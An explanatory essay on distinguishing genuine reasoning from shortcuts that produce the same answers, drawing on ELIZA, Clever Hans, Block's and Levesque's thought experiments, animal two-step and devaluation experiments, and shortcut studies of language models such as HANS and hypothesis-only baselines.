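# Telling reasoning apart from shortcuts that give the same answers

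## What counts as deliberation and what counts as a shortcut

Many questions have answers that depend on other things the solver has to work out first. The sum of two long numbers depends on the digits carried from one column to the next, and whether a person qualifies for a benefit may depend on age, income and address. A solver who works these things out and builds the answer from them will usually be right, but a solver who has only noticed that a certain kind of applicant tends to qualify will often be right too. In 1904, psychologists in Berlin had to determine which of the two a horse was doing. Today the problem arises mostly with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

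Deliberation here means computing the intermediate results that a problem calls for and using them to reach the answer. An intermediate result is a value the solver must work out along the way, such as a carried digit or the fact that links two other facts. A shortcut is a rule that skips those results and goes straight to the answer from surface features of the problem or from a stored association. The feature that triggers a shortcut is its cue, such as a word, a number or a familiar format. Whether a system deliberates or takes a shortcut depends on what it computes, not on whether its answer is right. It can deliberate and still make an arithmetic error, or use a shortcut that is right nineteen times out of twenty.

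### Two clerks

Suppose a city sells a cheap travel pass to anyone who is under 26, attends classes for at least 15 hours a week and lives within the city limits. A rule clerk works out each applicant's age from the date of birth, adds up the hours on the course list, finds the address on a map, and grants the pass if all three conditions hold. A keyword clerk grants the pass if the word "student" is on the form.

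On an ordinary day 100 forms come in. Eighty contain the word "student", and 77 of those applicants qualify. Two of the other 20 applicants also qualify. The keyword clerk and the rule clerk agree on 95 of the 100 forms, because most people in this city who write "student" are young, enrolled and local. The five disagreements come from people such as a 58-year-old who describes herself as a "mature student" and takes one evening class, or a 19-year-old apprentice who spends 20 hours a week at a vocational college and never uses the word.

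Another clerk might correctly fill in the age, class hours and district in boxes that the office keeps for its files, then stamp the form according to whether it contains "student". All the intermediate results are on paper, but none of them influences the decision. This clerk is also taking a shortcut, which is why the definition of deliberation requires a system to use its intermediate results, not only produce them.

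### ELIZA

One can only guess at the rule a clerk follows, but anyone can read the rules of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. A person typed a sentence, and the program replied in the manner of a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the procedure and printed the full script of rules, which work entirely by responding to cues in what the person typed.

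The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. It swaps certain words whatever the context, so "I" becomes "you", "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". Each keyword has a rank, and the program bases its reply on the keyword with the highest rank. In the printed script, "I" has no rank, which counts as zero, "everybody" has rank 2 and "computer" has rank 50. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", a reply based on "I" would be a dull echo, while "everybody" leads to "Who in particular are you thinking of".

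Each keyword has a list of templates, which the program tries in order. For example, the swap turns the input "You are very helpful" into "I are very helpful". The first template under "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires "I are", so it matches and splits the sentence into pieces, the fourth of which is "very helpful". Each template has its own list of stock phrases. The program takes the first phrase, "What makes you think I am", and adds the fourth piece to the end. The next time this template matches, the program uses the next phrase, so a user has to talk for a while before the repetition shows.

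When a sentence contains no keyword, the program replies with a stock line such as "Please go on" or sometimes returns to something the user said earlier. It can do this because it stores a reworked copy of any sentence whose leading keyword is "my". In the published conversation, the patient mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come, and much later types the single word "Bullies", which is not a keyword. The program then asks whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". No step in the procedure relates bullies to the boyfriend, though the reply reads like a therapist making a connection. The procedure also doesn't depend on what goes into the slots in its replies. Following the printed script, the program would ask a user who typed "I am made of cheese" whether they had come because they were made of cheese.

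Weizenbaum did not think that ELIZA understood anything. He proposed testing understanding by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, a test ELIZA would fail. If a man says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife, a listener can tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA cannot store this kind of intermediate result, because it discards every input except a few "my" sentences. Weizenbaum granted that the script contains some knowledge of the world. People who say "everybody" often have one particular person in mind, and a rule that uses this fact will often produce a fitting question. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation, and never meant it as a chatbot.

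People did take ELIZA for more than it was. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), repeats the story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges talk to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then pick out the person. The judges picked ELIZA as the person 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 21%. GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a humanlike character, reached 73%. ELIZA and GPT-4o both failed the test, but GPT-4o can do a great deal that ELIZA cannot. The judges' verdicts do not reflect this, because a conversation mostly shows how a system talks.

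### Clever Hans

Investigators had no script to read for the horse Hans, so they had to find the mechanism by experiment. His owner, Mr. von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had given him the kind of lessons a schoolchild gets. According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), the horse seemed able to add and multiply, tell the time, name the weekday of a given date, spell words from a table of letters and pick the wrong note out of a chord. He gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. He also answered strangers while his owner was away, which made fraud seem unlikely.

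In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks. Many newspaper readers concluded that Hans could think. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, points out in his introduction to the book that the commission had asked only whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose. That autumn Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst began investigating how Hans got his answers.

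Pfungst's main experiment tested whether Hans worked out the answers himself, in which case it should make no difference whether the questioner knew them. Pfungst held up number cards that only Hans could see, or he and von Osten each whispered a number into the horse's ear so that only Hans heard both. He alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or uncooperative horse.

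| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% correct (42 tests) | 8% correct (49 tests) |
| Finding a written word among placards | 100% correct (14 tests) | 0% correct (12 tests) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 correct | 3 of 31 correct |

Hans needed someone who knew the answer, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out what he was getting from that person. Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner, and in 6% of 35 when he certainly could not. An earlier round with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion, because Hans strained to look round them. In 39 of its 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those. Counting them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would make Hans right about half the time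 when he supposedly could not see the questioner, and would wrongly suggest that he did not need to.

Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the cue. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that the cue worked even when the questioner turned his back, because Hans was responding to the movement of the head, not to facial expressions as retellings often say.

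Pfungst confirmed that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements by giving the signals on purpose. When he lowered his head, with or without asking a question, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14 times. In von Osten's courtyard, the questioner had been doing the arithmetic, and Hans had been responding to his movements.

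### Language models

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It answers a question by adding one such piece after another. Nobody wrote its rules by hand the way Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's, so anyone who wants to know how it reached an answer has to investigate, as Pfungst did with the horse Clever Hans. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish the scores.

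Such a system can use much richer shortcuts than a list of 50 keywords. The cue may be a phrase, such as "two streets away" when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash. It may also be a whole question's similarity to others in the training text. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for this second possibility, in which a model can answer a question that was not in its training text by interpolating from similar questions and answers.

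In 2022, researchers found that language models do better on simple logic and mathematics when a prompt asks them to proceed step by step. The steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. Reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. A chain of thought seems to show the model's intermediate results, but the model may not use what it has written, just as the clerk filled in the boxes only for the files. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

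Specialists disagree about what reasoning models do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports Kambhampati's working hypothesis that they do something "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whose model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would. A keyword rule could not have produced that proof, but the same model could still use a shortcut instead of deliberating when a routine question contains a strong cue.

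### A matter of degree

Kambhampati's "somewhere in the middle" would make sense even for a person adding with a pencil. Someone who adds 47 and 38 recalls that 7 and 8 make 15, writes 5, carries 1, recalls that 4 and 3 make 7, and adds the carried 1 to get 85. The single-digit sums come from memory, but the carried 1 is an intermediate result that the answer depends on. Someone who has seen "47 + 38" often enough may recall 85 directly, without carrying. Other people fall in between, knowing some two-digit sums by heart and working out the rest.

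It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a system deliberates without saying about what. ELIZA also computes intermediate values before it replies, such as the rank of a keyword and the fourth piece of a sentence. But it uses those values to rearrange a sentence, and solving the problem the patient describes would require different ones. It is more useful to specify a problem and the intermediate results needed to solve it, then ask which of those results the system computes and uses, and on what kinds of input.

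Whether a system deliberates or takes a shortcut is a narrower question than whether it understands or is conscious. A pocket calculator deliberates about addition, because it carries digits, but hardly anyone thinks it is aware of anything. Hans was presumably aware of a good deal, yet he took a shortcut. Block defends a stronger thesis, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent. Someone who rejects this thesis can still want to know whether a clerk has looked at the date of birth.

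### New cases

Telling reasoning from shortcuts matters in practice because the two give different answers once the cases change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small neural network, a program that learns its rule from examples, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. The paper also describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned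 to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Their definition and the one by intermediate results usually pick out the same systems, since what a shortcut skips is often what differs in the new case. But the two can disagree. In a city where everyone who wrote "student" qualified and nobody else did, the keyword clerk would never make a mistake, while a person who adds correctly by carrying may still go wrong on a sum of forty digits. Failure on new cases is therefore evidence about the mechanism, and the pattern of failures is more informative than their number. Hans was reliable when the questioner stood within three and a half metres, got nothing right beyond four and a half, and grew less accurate towards evening. This pattern suggests that he relied on seeing small movements of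 the questioner's head, since distance and dusk make those harder to see but don't make sums harder.

This distinction matters less when someone can check the answers. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about how they do it, which is reasonable for a proof or a piece of code that someone can verify line by line. Mitchell replies that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can also trust a system where such checking isn't possible. A travel office that rechecked every form wouldn't need the clerk. And if the city raises the age limit to 30, the rule clerk changes one comparison, while the keyword clerk has no comparison to change and turns away the same people as before.

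## Why correct answers do not show how they were produced

In the travel office, the rule clerk and the keyword clerk agreed on 95 of 100 forms. An inspector who saw only those 95 decisions could not tell which clerk had made them, and seeing a thousand more forms on which the clerks agreed would not help. When two procedures would produce the same answer, that answer is not evidence for one procedure over the other.

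More than one procedure can produce any finite set of correct answers. A table that lists each question next to its answer will always do so, and shorter procedures often exist too. Someone who adds two-digit numbers column by column and never carries will get 23 + 45 right, along with every other sum in which no column reaches 10. About 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 are of this kind. This person would get full marks on a test of a thousand such sums, but would answer 75 instead of 85 for 47 + 38.

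### Block's machine

A table fails on any question it doesn't contain, but Block's argument against judging intelligence by behaviour starts from a table that contains every question. If a Turing test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in that time. Block imagines a large team writing out every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might work out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

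Besides its stored conversations, Block's machine needs only a simple search procedure. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. The store contains a suitable continuation for whatever the judge types, so the machine would have done equally well on questions that the judge never thought of asking. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, going first against one and second against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so anyone who watches only one board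 sees him play brilliant chess.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. On his view, the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism instead of refuting it. Block had considered some behavioural faults himself. A machine that stores last year's conversations has nothing apt to say about this morning's news, and it must eventually run out of conversation. He answered that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and that no human could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years. The disagreement seems to be about whether some possible stretch of behaviour must reveal that the machine lacks intelligence. If so, a tester with enough time could in principle detect this without looking inside. But on either view, an hour's transcript cannot distinguish the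 machine from a person, because Aunt Bertha could have typed every line of it.

However, the team could never finish its work. Block supposes that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

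Someone who wants to know how an actual system works can rule out any procedure that no physical object could carry out. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) used the laws of physics to work out how long a test a memorising machine could pass. In a post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at no more than a few seconds.

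### The Summation Room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) applied the same kind of limit to a much simpler task than conversation. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room writing convincing Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. Levesque replaced the Chinese in this thought experiment with arithmetic.

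Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book. Someone passes in a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back their sum. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible ten-digit number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and after twenty steps finds the sum printed there. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer.

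Each of the twenty numbers can take 10¹⁰ values, so Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, a generous estimate, and even then each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. He reckoned that about 10²⁰ entries were the most anyone could store at the time. A partial copy of that size would be useless, because the chance of finding a random sheet in it is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

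Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains four procedures, each of which uses the one before:

1. Look up two digits in a ten-by-ten table and read off the two-digit entry. For 7 and 8 the entry is 15.
2. Combine a single digit with a three-digit number by using the table three times. For 7 and 158, look up 7 and 8, which gives 15, and keep the 5. Look up the left-over 1 and the middle digit 5, which gives 06, and keep the 6. Look up the left-over 0 and the first digit 1, which gives 01, and keep the 1. The result is 165.
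3. Go through a column of twenty digits, combining each one with a running total by procedure 2.
4. Do this for the rightmost column, write down the last digit of the total, and use the other two digits as the starting total for the next column to the left. Continue to the leftmost column and write down its whole total.

A full sheet takes 600 look-ups in a table of 100 entries. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. The answer depends on intermediate results, the running totals and carried digits, so the person is also deliberating about the sum.

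The same table can be a shortcut on a short problem and one component of real addition on a longer one. Levesque also describes a Book D, which handles two columns at a time with a table of 100 by 100, and a Book C, which relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Someone who uses either book on a sheet of twenty numbers still has to build up a total and carry, so they are still adding, in larger chunks. But if the sheet held only two numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and its user would not be adding.

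Levesque concludes that nobcan reliably add up such sheets without doing something that counts as addition, and that an unrestricted conversation must be even harder to fake because it is far more complex. The step from sums to conversation is the weaker part of the argument. The Summation Room requires every digit of the answer, and there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sheets. Most real tests are less strict. If the person only had to say whether the total is above 100 billion, they could count the numbers that begin with 5 or higher and say yes if there are more than ten. This rule requires no giant book and no adding up of the numbers, and it is right more than four times in five on random sheets.

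Limits on size therefore rule out giant tables but not compact rules of thumb, such as the keyword clerk's one-line rule. Levesque accepts that a trick like ELIZA's can work if the conversation is restricted enough. Block suggests that a fairly small store of conversations combined with a set of such tricks might do as well as most people, since people also misread sentences and get bored in a long test. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers could not contain Book A, but it could contain a great many short rules.

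### One at a time or all at once

Experimental psychologists ran into the same problem when they tried to infer mental procedures from how long people take to answer. Suppose someone looks for a particular letter in a display of several. In serial processing they check one letter at a time, and in parallel processing they work on all of them at once. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* (Li, Kadohisa and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the simple serial account predicts. If each letter takes 40 milliseconds to check, a person needs 40 milliseconds per letter to establish that the target is missing. When the target is there, they find it about halfway through on average, so each extra letter adds only 20 milliseconds. In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that the time people took to search their short-term memory rose in a strikingly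 straight line with the number of items, and many psychologists came to treat such a line as the mark of serial processing.

A parallel process can produce the same line. Suppose all the letters share a person's fixed processing capacity. With five letters, each gets a fifth of the capacity and takes five times as long, so all five finish together after 200 milliseconds, exactly when a serial searcher finishes the fifth. Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that he and others found more realistic versions of this around 1970, and that he and Vorberg later proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. Even when the letters do not compete for capacity, a parallel search usually takes longer with more of them, because the slowest of ten tends to be slower than the slowest of two.

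Townsend complained that many researchers mentioned this problem briefly and then called their data serial anyway, on grounds such as simplicity. *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology* (2014) was still explaining that it is a fallacy to infer serial processing from a rising line. *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions* (2023) assumes that people who compare two stimuli alternate their attention between them, but notes that a model that takes in both at once would make identical predictions with different parameters.

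Townsend noted that other experiments can separate serial from parallel processing. In one, every item in the display is a target, and the number of items varies. A person can answer after finding a single target, so a serial searcher should need the same time for six targets as for two. A parallel search ends when the first target is identified, which tends to happen sooner with more targets unless processing capacity is very limited. According to Townsend, the results mostly favoured parallel processing. Li and colleagues analysed recordings from neurons in two monkeys looking at pairs of objects, and found signs of parallel processing just after the objects appeared and of serial processing later.

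### The two-step task

A commuter may turn left at a junction because she has figured out where the road leads, or because turning left has worked before. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed or model-based, since it uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. The second kind, called habitual or model-free, needs only a running estimate of how rewarding each action has been. Both usually lead to the same choice, so researchers designed the two-step task to tell them apart.

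*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulated players to test how well a two-step choice task tells planning apart from habit. On each trial the player first chooses between two actions, A and B. A usually leads to, say, a red room and B to a blue room, but on a random 30% of trials the destinations swap. In either room the player chooses between two further actions, then gets a reward or nothing. The chances of reward for these actions drift between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

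Suppose the player chooses A, lands in the blue room because of a swap, and gets a reward. A player who only keeps score will tend to choose A again because it led to a reward. A planner will tend to switch to B, because B usually leads to the blue room and the blue room is good at the moment. Researchers therefore measure the stay probability, which is how often a player repeats the first choice of the previous trial. For a score-keeper, it depends only on whether the previous trial gave a reward. For a planner, a reward raises it after the usual route and lowers it after a swap. Researchers have treated this crossover as the signature of planning.

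| What happened after choosing A | Score-keeper's next choice | Planner's next choice | Fixed rule's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red room, reward | Leans to A | Leans to A | A |
| Blue room, reward | Leans to A | Leans to B | B |
| Red room, no reward | Leans to B | Leans to B | B |
| Blue room, no reward | Leans to B | Leans to A | A |

The fixed rule in the last column matches the planner in every row without planning. Akam and colleagues built a simulated player that treats the end of the last trial as a cue. It chooses A after a reward in the red room or no reward in the blue one, and B in the other two cases. It learns these four responses by keeping a separate score for each situation, and after that it doesn't need to work out where an action leads.

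The players' winnings are not much help in telling them apart either. On the original task, the score-keeper won a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choices. Chance plays such a large part that planning gains almost nothing. Animals tend to give up on a complicated strategy that brings little extra reward, so researchers who work with them need a larger difference. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced version with swaps on only 20% of trials and a single action in each room. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two trade places every 50 trials. In this version, the score-keeper won on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%. A player who always made the better choice would win on 68%.

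This change also makes the fixed rule more rewarding. With rooms that give a reward on 80% and 20% of visits, the way the last trial ended indicates the better room four times out of five. Between changes of the good room, the rule should therefore win on about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61 of trials. In the simulations, the rule too beat the score-keeper.

The reduced task also produced a false positive. The score-keeper's stay probabilities showed the planner's crossover even though the score-keeper does not use the route. This happened because sorting trials by route and reward also sorts them by how good the first choice was. A reward by the usual route is more common after a good choice than after a bad one. The score-keeper mostly makes good choices when their scores are already much higher than the alternative's, so it is likely to repeat them anyway. The effect disappeared once the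 analysis included whether each choice had been the better one.

An experimenter could still detect the fixed rule, because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's depend on several. A subtler shortcut removes this difference by using all the trials so far to estimate which room is currently the good one, and choosing A or B accordingly. Its choices closely resembled a planner's, and on the reduced task its winnings did not differ significantly from the planner's. Statistical fitting could separate the two on ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but people in these experiments typically play about 200 trials. Akam and colleagues do not think most of the results with people are in doubt, because participants are told the structure of the task in advance and have little time to learn such a rule, whereas animals often train for much longer.

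In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice on a version of the task. Even with 181,323 trials, they could not tell from the choices whether the mice were planning or using the subtler shortcut. A standard planner learns the value of each room separately, while the shortcut assumes that when one room is good the other is bad. The researchers also recorded the activity of dopamine neurons, which respond to how much better or worse things turn out than expected. After a reward in one place, the response to arriving at the other place on the next trial was weaker, as the shortcut predicts. The recordings therefore favoured the shortcut, although internal recordings are also hard to interpret.

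### Outcome devaluation

An older test, called outcome devaluation, separates habit from planning by changing what a reward is worth. An animal learns to press a lever for a certain food. The experimenter then makes that food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the lever, and tests whether the animal still presses. An animal that presses to get the food should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on because pressing has always brought food before. The experimenter gives no food during the test, because a habitual animal could otherwise learn from the results that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

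According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first discovered that the result depends on how long the animals have trained. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final stage of training and the other spent seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had been working for. Before another, it had the same access to the other flavour, which left it just as full without reducing its appetite for the first. The two-day group pressed less after free access to the flavour they had worked for. The seven-day group showed no significant difference between the two tests.

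In a second test in the same experiment, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. Both groups had learned to press the right lever in training, so their success there could not have shown which group would go on pressing once it delayed the drink.

Devaluation works because habit and planning lead to different behavior in the test, and the animal is tested before it has had a chance to learn how to respond. The two-step task repeats the same four situations hundreds or thousands of times, so a player can learn what to do in each. If an experimenter devalued the drink every other day for months, a mouse could learn to press less whenever it had just had chocolate, and passing the test would no longer be a sign of planning.

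### Refuting a named shortcut

Once researchers had described the fixed rule for the two-step task, they could design a version in which it fails. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the usual links between first actions and second steps reverse from time to time. A rule such as "after a reward on the left, choose up" then gives the wrong choice whenever the links have changed, while a planner that keeps track of them can adjust. Akam and colleagues had proposed this change in 2015, but they cautioned that a fixed rule could still work if its cue combined where the rewards had come from with where each action had recently led. Such a rule is much harder to learn, so it is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

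A behavioural test can check whether a system relies on a particular shortcut if someone has described that shortcut precisely. The tester can work out what the shortcut would answer in each case and look for cases where deliberation gives a different answer. If the system reliably gives the deliberative answer there, it is not relying on that shortcut in those cases. The result is weaker evidence against shortcuts that nobody has described, since some of them may give the deliberative answer too. It supports deliberation more strongly when the remaining explanations would be less likely to produce the same answers.

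The travel office's inspector could send in twenty forms from middle-aged evening students and young apprentices. If a clerk gets them all right, the inspector can rule out that the clerk only looks for the word "student". But a clerk who also looks for "apprentice" and "evening class" would get them all right too. To write a form that catches this rule, the inspector would first have to think of it.

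## Naming the possible shortcut and checking whether it passes the test

The inspector in the travel office could send in forms that catch the keyword clerk because the inspector already suspected that the clerk was relying on the word "student". An evaluator of a language model usually has to identify a possible shortcut first. One place to look is how people wrote the test, because anyone who writes hundreds of questions for pay falls into habits. It also helps to read the questions that a system gets right every time and look for what they have in common.

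The evaluator then has to turn the suspicion into a rule that a simple program could apply to every question on the test, and count how often the rule is right. "The system reacts to keywords" is too vague for this, but the keyword clerk's rule gives an answer for every form, including those without the word.

### A test of 200 forms

Suppose the city wants to replace its clerks with a program and tests two candidates, A and B, on 200 old forms. The keyword rule gets 170 forms right, and each program gets 182 right.

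| | 170 forms the rule gets right | 30 forms the rule gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 170 | 0 | 170 (85%) |
| Program A | 170 | 12 | 182 (91%) |
| Program B | 155 | 27 | 182 (91%) |

We can distinguish the rule from checking age, hours and address only on the 30 forms that the rule gets wrong. B gets 90% of those right, about the same as on the rest, so the word doesn't seem to affect it. A makes no mistakes when the word points to the right answer, but gets only 12 of 30 right when it points to the wrong one, slightly worse than chance. A probably relies on the word for most forms.

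The city's test for this purpose has only 30 questions, so a program that gets 12 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The city can find this out before it tests any program by running the rule.

Some shortcuts are harder to write down without looking inside the model, such as skipping a linking fact, guessing a sum from rough patterns in its digits, or using an exact trick for a long computation. Researchers have had more success writing down rules that depend on a cue in one part of the question, on words that two parts share, or on a statistic of the whole question.

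### A cue in one part of the question

In sentence inference, a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, must be false or could be either. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to choose among these three labels from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, nobody can work out whether the hypothesis follows from it. On a large dataset called SNLI, the classifier was still right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

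The crowd workers who wrote SNLI were shown a photo caption and had to write one sentence for each label. People who need a contradiction often write "not", so the word hints at the label. A classifier given only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues tested. Its largest relative gains were on the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit assigned labels. The hints remain when language models write the sentences. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had three language models recreate part of SNLI, and classifiers given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy.

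Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a similar problem in a task about arguments. One item has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The system has to pick the assumption that connects them, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got 77% right in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao looked at the items that were easy for BERT in run after run and suspected that the word "not" in one of the two assumptions was the cue.

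"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" measures the usefulness of a cue with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items in which the cue appears in only one of the options, and productivity is the share of those items in which that option is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. A rule that picks the option with "not" and guesses on all other items would therefore score about 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.57. That is better than chance but far below BERT's 77%, so this word alone cannot explain BERT's score.

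Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, so it could rely only on cues in the assumptions. Its best run reached 71%. Adding just the reason raised this to 75%, and adding just the claim raised it to 73%. They added the two gains to the 71% and concluded that cues account for the whole 77%. This calculation is a little unreliable, because the gains might not add together when BERT gets both the claim and the reason, and each figure is the best of 20 runs.

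Their second experiment is more convincing. They added a copy of every test item with the claim negated. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the other assumption becomes the right one. Each assumption is then right once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the assumptions gets exactly half of the items right. BERT's best run on this test reached 53%.

Negation could still mislead a much stronger model a few years later. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 sentence pairs and added a phrase such as "and green is not red", which does not change the right answer, to the hypotheses. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The odd text itself may account for part of the drop, because adding a phrase without a negation, such as "and red is red", repeated five times, also lowered GPT-4's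 accuracy, to 67.4%.

### Word overlap

A shortcut can also use both sentences but ignore how their words relate. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems treat the hypothesis as true whenever all its words occur in the premise. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and does not imply it. In MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, the rule applied to 2,419 pairs and was right for 2,158 of them, or 89%.

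McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs. Some items also fit narrower versions of the rule. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the hypothesis "The actor danced" is an unbroken stretch of the premise. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the hypothesis "The artist slept" is a complete clause.

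BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, it was almost always right when the word-overlap rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT scored less than 10% on most kinds of item, where guessing would have scored 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so the word-overlap rule probably didn't cause their mistakes.

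HANS shows what BERT did when the words overlapped completely. The strict rule applies to less than 1% of the training pairs, so most of BERT's ordinary score of 84% must have come from something else, perhaps a looser version of the rule or some real comparison of the sentences. The training data seems to have been the main cause of BERT's failure on HANS. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, though it still failed on some kinds of sentence that they had held back from training.

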